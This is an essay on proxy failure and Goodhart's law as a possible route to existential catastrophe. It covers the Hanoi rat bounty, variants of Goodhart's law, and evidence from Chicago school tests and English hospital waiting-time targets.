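# Proxy failure as a way to lose what we value during rapid technological change

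## Goals, proxies and the argument in outline

Proxy failure happens when people start to reward a measure that stands for a goal, and the measure stops tracking the goal as a result. For example, parents, teachers and governments want children to get a good education, but nobody can observe that directly, so schools set tests and treat the marks as a sign of what pupils have learned. The marks are a fairly good sign as long as little depends on them. Once a ministry ties budgets or careers to the marks, teachers have a reason to spend the spring term on past papers, and marks can then rise while education stays the same or gets worse. The argument about civilisation as a whole is that technology might make people so good at raising their measures, and so much faster at that than at noticing what the measures miss, that they lose much of what they valued, perhaps for good.

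### The basic terms

A *goal* is whatever a person, an institution or a society cares about, whether or not anyone can measure it. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) lists life satisfaction, fitness for the future job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizenship among the outcomes people want from education, and notes that these are long-term, hard to measure and often in conflict. A *proxy* is a measurable or available stand-in that people pursue or reward in place of the goal. Oliver Braganza, who studies proxies, told the University of Bonn (2023) that people use them because they cannot capture the actual goal perfectly. An *unmentioned feature* is anything that matters to the goal but does not count in the proxy. For example, if the proxy for education is a test that covers only arithmetic and reading, curiosity is an unmentioned feature.

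*Proxy failure* happens when a proxy partly or completely stops tracking its goal once people reward the proxy, select for it or maximise it. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) proposed the term in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* as a common name for effects that economists, ecologists, machine-learning researchers and others had described separately. They argue that rewarding an imperfect proxy, or selecting for it, tends by itself to weaken the match between proxy and goal, though the failure is often only partial. Proxy failure requires a measure that worked and then works less well because of what people do with it. A test that was bad from the start is a different problem, since it would be just as uninformative if nobody's salary depended on it.

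How far a proxy diverges from its goal depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly and widely a system searches for ways to raise the proxy. A teacher who glances at pupils' marks applies very little, while a national league table that decides bonuses and school closures applies a great deal, because thousands of people look for any way to raise them.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, put this into symbols. Let s be a possible state of the system, such as one way of running a school. The goal gives each state a value G(s). The person in charge, whom they call the regulator, knows too little to act on G(s), so uses a metric M(s) instead and permits only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. If an inspectorate closes every school with an average mark below 50, M(s) is the average mark and c is 50. Raising c to 70 rules out more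 ways of running a school, which makes the selection stronger. The notation assumes a single coherent G, and schooling may not have one. If parents and employers want incompatible things from a school, no M(s) can match both, and somebody will be dissatisfied with any measure, however lightly the inspectorate applies it.

### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

People usually call this idea Goodhart's law and quote it in words that Charles Goodhart did not write. He was probably not the first to have the idea. Manheim gives priority to Donald Campbell, an American social scientist whose paper on how governments evaluate their social programmes circulated in the mid-1970s and reached a journal in 1979. Campbell wrote, in a sentence quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant, that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator,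 and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, people trusted the census but not the voting figures, even though elaborate precautions surrounded the vote and hardly any surrounded the census. Campbell thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census data to make political decisions. In Texarkana, private contractors who taught disadvantaged children were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores, and they were teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the scores became the aim.

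Goodhart's remark came out of monetary policy. He was a senior adviser at the Bank of England, and he describes the background in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, as a manageable step towards their real objective of controlling inflation. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of adding up the money in an economy) that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is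 placed upon ...".

Goodhart meant the remark more or less as a joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He later told an interviewer (Radix UK, *Big data*) that it had made him better known than perhaps hundreds of more serious academic articles. He still uses the original wording, which he and Hennessy repeat in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). Its meaning is fairly narrow. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that Goodhart had in mind regularities that were real but depended heavily on the institutions of the period when the data were collected. McIntyre (2000) notes that financial firms can easily devise new types of asset, so when a central bank starts to control one definition of money, the old figures soon describe a banking system that no longer exists.

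The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the spread of auditing in British universities. She was following an essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

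These three claims differ. Goodhart's is about a statistical relationship and its usefulness for control. If the relationship collapses, the central bank loses an instrument, but inflation doesn't necessarily get worse. Strathern's is about the quality of measures in general. Taken literally, it means every target is a bad measure, which is a stronger claim than the partial failure that John and colleagues describe. Campbell's is a matter of degree, because the corruption grows as people use the indicator more. Campbell is also the only one of the three who says in the law itself that the activity suffers as well as the measurement, so that children may learn less in addition to their marks becoming less informative. An argument about losing what people value needs this claim about the activity, which Strathern doesn't make.

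Some later versions also drop Campbell's and Goodhart's condition that people use the number to decide or control something. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. Campbell, by contrast, considered the Chicago census trustworthy because so little had depended on it.

### Two things that can go missing

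Suppose a government will close any school whose reading scores fall below a set threshold. The teachers care about literature and would like to teach whole novels, but they drill pupils on short comprehension passages to keep the school open. The pupils leave having read almost nothing. This is a *loss of valued outcomes*, in which people care about a goal as much as before but achieve less of it.

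The same school might instead have a much better test, one that pupils can only do well on by reading widely. The pupils read widely, but over the years the staff come to think only about the score, until the head teacher would happily accept higher scores with no reading at all. No child has lost anything yet, but the school has suffered a *loss of the valuing itself*, in which people or institutions stop caring about the goal and care about the proxy instead. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls much of this *value capture*. Management researchers use the term *surrogation* when, as Manheim describes it, managers forget that their measures are imperfect and treat them as identical to their goals.

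The two losses often come together, but the people involved experience them differently. Teachers who hate the drilling can complain, resign or vote for someone else. If the staff no longer value reading itself, none of them has a complaint, and they would not see a problem to fix if the good test stopped tracking reading.

### When a loss is existential

A country can recover from a bad testing regime, but the argument about civilisation concerns losses that would be permanent. Its main term, "existential risk", was introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines it as the risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely or suffer "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction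 of humanity's long-term potential. Taken together, these definitions make an *existential catastrophe* an event or process that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, with or without extinction.

Bostrom divides existential risks into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Proxy failure fits most naturally under flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches technological maturity (productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum) in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Such a civilisation is rich by definition and may be very populous. Bostrom points out that the world wars and the Spanish flu scarcely register on a graph of world population, and that an existential catastrophe is especially bad because it destroys the future that would otherwise have followed, not because the population falls.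 If so, a growing population doesn't show that we are safe. Population and output are themselves proxies, and they could climb for a very long time after most of the friendship, understanding, beauty or whatever else made the growth worth having had gone.

Whether such a future has lost anything depends on the standard used to judge it. A civilisation that had come to value its proxies as ends might be doing very well by its own members' preferences. Bostrom instead judges outcomes by the value it is ethically warranted to assign them, which may differ from any particular agent's preferences. He allows that descendants who differ from us, even in their biology, might be a great improvement. A change of values is therefore a catastrophe only if it permanently makes the future much worse.

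The definition of existential catastrophe is not fully settled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions and asks whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). The choice could matter a lot for proxy failure. A technologically mature civilisation devoted to proxies would still have the physical means to do something better, so one could say that its potential is intact. But if there is almost no chance that it ever will do better, most of the expected value is lost.

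### The argument

With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Proxies are unavoidable.** Large institutions cannot act directly on most of what they care about and have to rely on stand-ins. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, makes the claim for competitive systems in particular, with profit standing in for value to consumers and journal impact factors for scientific value.
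2. **Rewarding a proxy separates it from its goal**, at least in part.
3. **Strong pursuit of a proxy can lower true value.** Past some point, extra effort on the proxy leaves people with less of the goal than they had before.
4. **People and institutions adopt proxies as their own aims.**
5. **Competition favours this.** Those who pursue the proxy wholeheartedly tend to displace those who hold back for the sake of the goal.
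6. **Fast technological change strengthens the process.** It increases optimisation pressure sooner than it improves anyone's ability to see and repair the damage.
7. **Correction fails.** The situation reaches *lock-in*, a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to change, before people put it right.
8. **The loss is very large.** What has gone by then is most of the value that the future could have held.

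Rapid technological change could therefore lead to an existential catastrophe through proxy failure, even if humanity survives and no one wanted the catastrophe.

The conclusion is only that proxy failure could make us lose what we value, so the premises need only be possible together. To estimate how probable this is, we would have to estimate how likely each premise is given the ones before it. Multiplying eight separate guesses would be a mistake because the premises are not independent. For example, people who have adopted the proxy as their own aim are less likely to try to correct anything.

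Not every version of the argument needs all eight claims. Competition might force people to serve a proxy they privately despise, so that they lose the outcomes they value while still valuing them. The claim that strong pursuit of a proxy lowers true value is also unnecessary in one kind of case. A proxy that merely stopped doing any good, while absorbing nearly all of a civilisation's resources, would waste most of that civilisation's potential without making anything worse than it is today. The argument is harder to make without the claim that correction fails. People have abandoned bad targets before, and if they can keep doing so at the speed of new technology, proxy failure remains a recurring and sometimes serious problem that falls well short of an existential catastrophe.

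## How a measure comes apart from its goal

In the spring of 1902, the French officials who governed Hanoi feared bubonic plague and offered a reward for every dead rat. John and colleagues open their general account of proxy failure with this case. Rat catchers went into the sewers and brought up more and more corpses. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* puts the count at 20,112 rats for 21 June alone, though the surviving records are incomplete. Yet there seemed to be as many rats underground as before. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began to pay for tails instead, at one cent each, and opened the scheme to everyone. Residents brought in thousands. Then live rats without tails appeared around the city, perhaps because people had let them go to breed, and some residents were farming rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now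 worthless rats and the rat population surged.

### Regulator, goal, agent and proxy

The account has four roles. The *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting others. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government, and its *goal* was a city with fewer rats. The *agents* are those the regulator rewards or selects, in this case the rat catchers and later the residents. The *proxy* was first rat corpses and then tails.

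The same person or aim can have different roles depending on which part of a system one considers. The officials wanted fewer rats in order to reduce plague, so their goal was itself a proxy. A head of department regulates her staff and is an agent of the directors above her. John and colleagues also apply the roles to cases where nobody needs to have the goal in mind. When peahens choose peacocks by their tails, the peahens are the regulator and the health of their offspring is the "goal".

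### Why regulators use proxies at all

The officials would have done better to pay directly for a fall in the number of rats, but they had no way to do so. John and colleagues give three reasons why regulators usually can't reward their goal directly.

One constraint is limited *legibility*. A regulator can reward only what it can observe, and nobody could run a continuous census of Hanoi's rats. Even a perfect census wouldn't have told the officials whom to pay, because a fall in the total benefits everyone, whether or not they hunted rats. Another constraint is limited prediction. A perfect proxy would have to score every action by all its consequences, including those nobody has thought of yet, so the officials would have had to foresee the rat farms. The last constraint is the need to choose. To be consistent, a regulator that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, so it has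 to rank its options. That amounts to scoring them on a single scale, even if many measures feed into the score.

The need to choose explains why there is a single scale, but not why the scale is wrong. A committee that ranks job candidates after a long discussion also meets that need. John and colleagues count such an implicit ranking as a proxy too. This makes the claim that proxies are unavoidable easier to defend but also weaker, because it no longer follows that institutions need explicit metrics. The evolutionary biologist David Haig discusses the choice between explicit metrics and personal judgement in a commentary on the article, *Subjective and objective corruption of intuition and rational choice* (2024). Published criteria are easier for agents to game, but they leave judges less room to favour people they like. An institution that gives up metrics for personal judgement may therefore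 only exchange one kind of corruption for another.

### What pushes proxy and goal apart

An imperfect proxy can work well for a long time. John and colleagues argue that pressure towards failure arises when two conditions are both met. First, the proxy has consequences for the agents, such as pay, rank or survival, and the pressure grows with the stakes. Second, the system is complex enough that there are many ways to score well on the proxy while partly bypassing the goal.

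Officials in Hanoi paid residents a cent for each rat tail to encourage them to hunt rats. Killing a wild rat earned the cent and lowered the rat population. But residents could also earn it by cutting off a rat's tail and releasing the animal, which left the population unchanged, while blocking a drain where rats nested lowered the population and earned nothing. Some people found it more efficient to farm rats for their tails than to hunt them. Farming worked directly against the goal by adding rats, whereas in many other schemes the participants only divert time and money from the goal.

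John and colleagues suggest that in more complex systems, the best way to raise the proxy is less likely to also be the best way to serve the goal. Complex systems offer more ways to raise the proxy, and those that raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this hypothesis rigorously. They add that a proxy's designer has a limited range of circumstances in mind, while an unlimited range could arise later, so even random change will tend to weaken the link between proxy and goal. Rewarding people for raising the proxy speeds this up, because they look for circumstances in which it is easy to raise.

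A measure can stop tracking its goal even if nobody cheats. The historian Michael Vann, in an interview for Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, called the Hanoi affair "a story of the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful", and the rat farmers certainly knew what they were doing. But if each resident had kept to the method he started with, and those who earned too little had given up, most of the tails would eventually have come from farms, even though no one had changed his behaviour to exploit the scheme.

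John and colleagues use addiction as an example. They treat bursts of the brain chemical dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for the value of an action. Many addictive drugs raise this signal directly, whatever the action is worth to the person, and the neural connections that lead to drug use grow stronger. The agents in this case are patterns of brain activity that compete for attention and energy but have no intentions, so they can't be gaming the proxy.

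### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways selection or reward can break the relationship between a metric and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The *regressional* variant needs nothing except noise. Write the proxy as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is everything else that affects the score. Let G and X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that a pupil scores 4. How much has the pupil learned, on the same scale? Since G and X have the same distribution, neither is likelier than the other to account for the high score, and on average each contributes half of it. The expected value of G is therefore 2. For any score m, the formula is

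E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(X)).

If the noise had a variance of 3 instead of 1, the expected G for the same score of 4 would be only 1. So a test can be accurate on average across all pupils and still overstate what the top scorers have learned. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

It is also fairly harmless in this simple form. A pupil who scores 4 has about a 1 in 400 chance of having learned less than the average pupil, and picking the highest scorer is still the best policy. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* credits Garrabrant with the general point about correlated normal variables.

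Noise is more dangerous when it is larger for some options than for others, as another example from Arbital shows. Five actions are really worth $10 each, and our estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five others would lose $20 each, but we know so little about them that our estimates have a standard deviation of $100. If we choose the action with the highest estimate, we will pick one of the losing actions about nine times out of ten. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. The standard remedy is to discount high estimates according to how uncertain they are, but this works only if we have judged the uncertainty correctly.

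In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship with the goal. A straight line may fit a gentle curve well over the familiar range but be badly wrong further out. The relationship itself can also change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so a given reading then goes with more damage than in ordinary weather.

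The *causal* variant arises when the regulator's intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, an accurate model of wind speeds may become inaccurate if someone uses it to decide where to build many windmills, because the windmills can slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe two school tests whose results are correlated, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains test-taking in general, scores on both tests may rise, but a pupil's score on one will probably be less useful for predicting their score on the other.

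The *adversarial* variant involves agents whose goals differ from the regulator's. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. The Hanoi bounty follows the same pattern and is better documented.

Mihnea Moldoveanu, who studies management, gives a modern example in *Regulator and agent sophistication as an explanation-generating engine for proxy failure dynamics* (2024). A saleswoman earns a quarterly commission of 10% on her first million dollars of sales, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. If she closes $4 million of sales evenly over the year, she earns $400,000. If she moves them all into one quarter, she earns $650,000, and the company pays $250,000 more for the same sales. Moldoveanu doubts that rewriting the contract will be enough, because the company hired her for knowing more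 about selling than her managers do.

Agents can also benefit from a selection process that offers them no reward. In the example with the score of 4, noise accounts for 2 points on average, so a regulator who selects high scorers also selects for noise. Suppose a publisher wants more schools to use its workbooks and gives them to schools whose marks depend most on exam technique. If an inspectorate then expands the schools with the highest marks, it will also spread the workbooks.

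John and colleagues group the regressional and extremal variants together as errors of inference, in which the regulator reads too much into the score but the world doesn't change. They consider the adversarial variant a special case of the causal one, and in both, someone changes the world. The distinction matters for Campbell's claim that the activity suffers along with the measurement. An error of inference harms the activity only when someone acts on it, as with the choice among the ten actions, whereas the rat farms did harm directly. No variant alone determines how far the goal will fall, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines separate outcomes, from the goal reaching its maximum to it falling to its minimum.

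### What limits the separation

Pressure towards proxy failure doesn't guarantee it. A scheme may *collapse* once the proxy has moved too far from the goal, as the Hanoi rat bounty did. Collapse limits how long the damage lasts, though in Hanoi it also led to the release of the rats.

Sometimes a proxy remains informative despite *inflation*. If every job applicant adds the same number of certificates to their application, the employer can still rank them as before, though the applicants have wasted time and money. But if the scale has a top, as with the degree classes that worried Strathern, continued inflation eventually makes the ranking less informative.

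A *direct causal tie* between proxy and goal makes the proxy hard to fake. Many biologists have thought that the red and yellow colours of some male birds and fish have such a tie, because the pigments require a lot of resources or depend on the animal's metabolism. But some male fish can make alternative pigments that may require fewer resources, and some male birds have feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment. So a tie that seems secure may just be one that agents haven't yet found a way around.

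The remaining limit, to which John and colleagues give the most weight, is *selection on the regulator itself*. A company that wants profit might judge its sales department by revenue, while the department judges its staff by the number of telephone calls they make. The staff then cut their calls short and sell less. The head of sales has a reason to notice, because her own figures are falling. If she doesn't, the managers above her have a reason to step in, and if nobody acts the company may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this a *proxy cascade*, in which pressure at the top limits proxy failure at every level below. They contrast it with an apocryphal story about a Soviet factory that no competitor could put out of business. The factory made millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded it for the number it produced, and a single enormous nail when they switched to weight.

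The cascade protects only the measure at the top. A company whose internal targets hurt its profits loses ground to competitors, but profit doesn't account for the pollution the company causes. John and colleagues accept that markets don't automatically serve society's goals, and they expect proxy failure to be most persistent where regulators face few constraints. A civilisation has no outside competitor to replace it if its highest-level measures go wrong, so competition is least reliable at limiting the losses that would matter most.

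### The proxy treadmill

When agents exploit a proxy, regulators can change the rules, and agents can then adapt to the new ones. Haig and Dakota McCoy, one of John's co-authors, call this arms race the *proxy treadmill*. It makes systems unstable because no version of the proxy stays reliable for long. It also leads regulators to demand higher levels of the proxy and add new requirements. Universities, for example, look at extracurricular activities because grades have become less informative.

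Their original case is pregnancy. Mothers' bodies once used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an early embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved their own hormone that mimics it. Over several rounds, it seems, mothers came to require more of the signal, embryos came to produce enormous quantities, and the embryos' hormone changed to last longer in the blood.

An institution that gets off the treadmill alone can put itself at a disadvantage. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and the university eventually dropped the policy. But a treadmill can also move a system towards its goal if the regulator keeps up. Drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies spent much of the twentieth century in a similar contest, and medicines are far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

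Whether the regulator can keep up depends partly on speed. In *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals* (2024), the ecologist Keith Harris compares three rates: how fast agents invest more in a signal, how fast the difficulty of producing extra signal falls, and how fast observers change which signals they rely on. If the difficulty hardly changes and observers adjust quickly, signals that are hard to produce can stay reliable. If the difficulty falls faster than investment rises, even these signals eventually inflate. By this reasoning, a technology that makes a sign of quality easy to produce would weaken the sign even if everybody's motives stayed the same.

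### Objections in the commentaries

In *Proxies, heuristics, and goal alignment* (2024), one of twenty commentaries published with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the psychologist Bruce Burns points to heuristics as a large class of proxies that don't decay. For example, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and doctors can successfully decide how to treat heart-attack patients by answering at most three yes-or-no questions. Such heuristics are sometimes wrong, but they don't get worse with use as the bounty on rat tails did. Burns thinks this may be because the regulator and the agent share a goal. Doctors and hospitals, for instance, both want to treat the patients who will benefit most. If the residents of Hanoi had cared about the rats as much as the officials did, paying for tails might have worked reasonably well. The remedy might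 then be to align people's goals, and a better proxy might not help.

John and colleagues' account already allows for this case. Nothing normally rewards a memory for coming to mind easily, so their feedback condition isn't met and they would expect no pressure towards failure. They also agree that shared goals help, and suggest that employees who believe in a company's purpose may watch for new ways of gaming its targets. But conflicting goals can't fully explain proxy failure, because addictive drugs and statistical noise can cause it without having goals. Heuristics may also become vulnerable once someone profits from them. An advertiser who gains whenever a brand comes to mind has a reason to make it come to mind more often than its quality deserves.

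The social scientists Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failures in practice*, accept the mechanism but think it covers only some of the harm that proxies do. Scientific publishers have profit margins of 20 to 40%, helped by public subsidies, legal monopolies over articles, and researchers whom they don't pay for writing and reviewing. Profit is a poor measure of these companies' performance, and no feedback loop was needed to make it one. This objection seems right. It also means that a stable proxy isn't necessarily harmless, since a society could lose just as much by pursuing a measure that was bad from the start.

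The social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols thinks the goal is often the problem. In *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* (2024), he argues that the officials in Hanoi were trying to build a new France in Asia, and that French sewers in a tropical climate were an ideal home for rats. No way of counting dead rats could have saved the plan. He also argues that abstract goals such as justice or sanctity have no correct measure, and that institutions can survive for centuries on an illusion of success. If so, collapse limits proxy failure less reliably than the rat bounty suggests. John and colleagues partly allow for this, saying that uninformative proxies can persist when the regulator is under little pressure.

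Two other commentators question what counts as a failure. John and colleagues describe opossums, whose newborns race to the mother's teats. One observer saw 18 compete for 13 places. The young are born with very strong forearms, which John and colleagues interpret as overinvestment in passing the mother's test. The biologist Peter Nonacs replies in *The cost of success or failure for proxy signals in ecological problems* (2024) that a newborn that wins a teat but dies before breeding has gained nothing in evolutionary terms, so selection should favour the same balance of strength and health that suits the mother. The philosopher Tuomas Pernu argues more broadly, in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* (2024), that what is a failure for one system is a success for another.

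John and colleagues say much the same in the article, where they tie every claim of failure to the goal of a particular regulator. Their example is aspartame, which tastes sweet but provides few calories, so it defeats the biological function of the taste for sweetness but gives a dieter what they want. Claims about a whole economy also need to specify whose goal they refer to, because rising sales of addictive food may be a failure for the people who eat it and a success for the companies that sell it.

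## What official targets have done to schools, hospitals and statistics

Nobody knows how many rats Hanoi had before or after the bounty, so the case shows how a proxy can fail but not how much harm the failure did. Some modern targets have better records. Researchers can compare the official figure with one that people had less reason to raise, such as scores on another exam, patient survey results or the light a country gives off at night. They can then check whether the proxy stopped tracking the goal, and whether the goal itself got worse or only improved less than reported. The records also show who noticed the problem and how long it took to change anything. The results vary a lot, and one much-criticised target probably saved thousands of lives.

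### Test scores in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago became the first large American city to attach serious consequences to a school test. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Those who failed went to summer school, and those who failed again repeated the year. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. In the first year, 71 elementary schools went on probation.

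In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) used individual pupils' records to predict what Chicago's scores would have been if earlier trends had continued. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in maths and 0.2 in reading. The gain in maths was about a quarter of the usual difference between one grade and the next. There was no such rise in other large midwestern cities, which had no comparable policy.

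Chicago's pupils also took an Illinois state test, to which the city attached no penalties. Their scores on it were already rising before the policy and mostly rose no faster afterwards. On the Iowa maths test, pupils improved by 3.9 percentage points on basic questions such as computation, but by only 1.7 points on questions involving estimation, data or word problems. In reading, they improved nearly twice as much on the last fifth of the test as on the first fifth, which suggests they were concentrating for longer. Jacob concludes that the gains came mainly from effort and from skills specific to the Iowa test.

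Test scores therefore became a less accurate measure of learning, but pupils probably didn't learn less overall. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob argues that children who get better at adding fractions have learned something, even if it doesn't help them on a different exam. He also warns against treating the whole gap between the two tests as score inflation, because the state test put more weight on problem-solving and pupils may have stopped trying on it once it no longer mattered. Scores in science and social studies rose too, although the gains in maths and reading were two to four times as large.

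Some children may have lost out. The share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6% to 13.9%, and schools held back more pupils in grades where the policy didn't require it. Weak pupils in special education often didn't count towards their school's result, so teachers had a reason to put them there. Some of these pupils may have benefited from the extra help, but the average scores don't show whether they did.

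Other teachers changed the answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for odd patterns in the answer sheets, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers, or pupils getting the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

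In 2002 the head of the city's schools invited Jacob and Levitt to try out their method for detecting cheating by teachers. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) reports that the city retested 117 classrooms under close supervision, three to four weeks after the original test. In classes where both the gains and the answer sheets had looked suspicious, reading scores fell by an average of 16.2 points, more than a pupil normally gains in a year. Classes with large gains and ordinary answer sheets kept their gains in reading and lost only a little in maths. The method therefore distinguished cheating from good teaching, at least on average.

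Cheating explains very little of the overall rise in scores, but the city was slow to deal with it. It had been retesting about 100 classrooms a year for quality control, yet Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in ten years in which it had disciplined anyone for cheating on the Iowa test. After the 2002 retests, about six years into the policy, it fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper.

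Chicago kept using high-stakes tests, and similar suspicions came up again. In 2020 the school system's inspector general reported unusual pauses during a later test, and said that Chicago's pupils spent a very different amount of time on it than pupils elsewhere. District officials strongly disputed the findings, as Chalkbeat reported in *Chicago district defends academic record as inspector general presents critical report*. The inspector general's office recommended that teachers whose evaluations depended on the results should no longer supervise the test alone, and that the agreement supervisors sign should include penalties for cheating. The city was still discussing these fairly basic precautions 24 years after it had raised the stakes.

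### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the British government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services in England, based on about 50 kinds of target. A few key targets, many of them about waiting times, mattered most. Managers who missed them faced public embarrassment and sometimes the sack. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet planning. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also had publicly funded health services but didn't use star ratings, so they are a useful comparison.

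Reported waits in England fell sharply. At the end of March 2003, hardly anyone on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target became part of the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, note that the other UK countries had the same ambulance target, but only England made it part of a ranking. The target had little effect until managers had something to lose, which also gave them a reason to game it.

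Some of the reported improvement wasn't real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some records showed suspiciously many arrivals just within eight minutes. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in this category and others more than 50%. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients said so when surveyed. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

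One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target, so those ambulances weren't available for anyone else.

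It is hard to say whether patients overall were better or worse off. Bevan and Hood accept that the reported improvements were dramatic, but say nobody knows how far they were genuine or how much gaming offset them. Nobody audited the data systematically, and most of the evidence of gaming came from scattered inquiries and anecdotes. Bevan and Hood note that a suspicious reader might see the lack of a systematic audit as deliberate, because one could have embarrassed the ministers announcing the successes.

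### Did the four-hour target save lives?

The four-hour target for emergency departments looks like an obvious case of proxy failure. The King's Fund's *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean* describes it as arguably the health service's highest-profile target. From December 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and the government lowered this to 95% in November 2010. The four-hour limit was arbitrary, but staff clearly worked to it. In 2011–13, more than 10% of patients left the department in the last ten minutes before the limit, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020). Critics worried that staff were rushing patients out at the expense of their care.

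In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) tried to measure how the four-hour target affected patients. They couldn't compare hospitals with and without the target, because it applied to every public hospital in England, and nobody had systematically collected waiting times before it began. Instead, they used the rush before the limit. If far more patients than expected leave after 3 hours 55 minutes, and far fewer after 4 hours 30 minutes, the target has presumably moved some patients from the later time to the earlier one. They estimated the smooth pattern of waits that would have occurred without a target, and used it to work out how many patients the target had moved and then whether more or fewer patients had died than expected.

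They estimate that the affected patients waited 21 minutes less on average, and that 14% fewer of them died within 30 days. The effect on deaths shrank over time. A year after the visit, 8.7% had died, compared with an estimated 9% without the target. The Institute for Fiscal Studies calculates that, because the affected group was so large, this still meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

The result assumes that staff did not mainly hurry patients who were more likely to survive anyway. Gruber and colleagues found little meaningful difference in hospital records between the hurried patients and the others, but doctors can see things that records leave out. Other findings make the result more believable. Mortality fell most among patients with conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where fast treatment matters, and there was no effect for several cancers, where an hour or two makes little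 difference. The target also led to a larger increase in admissions when wards were less crowded, but it didn't save more lives then, which suggests that the shorter waits saved lives and the extra admissions did not.

The target still distorted medical decisions. It increased admissions by about 12%, and many of the extra patients received little treatment on the ward, so hospitals had probably admitted them only to meet the target. Costs rose by about £95 for each affected patient, or 5%. Even so, the Institute for Fiscal Studies found that the cost of each healthy year gained was broadly in line with what the health service pays for other treatments. A target can therefore distort behaviour and still do more good than harm. Here that was probably because waiting is dangerous for very ill patients, so it was hard to improve the figure without helping at least some of them.

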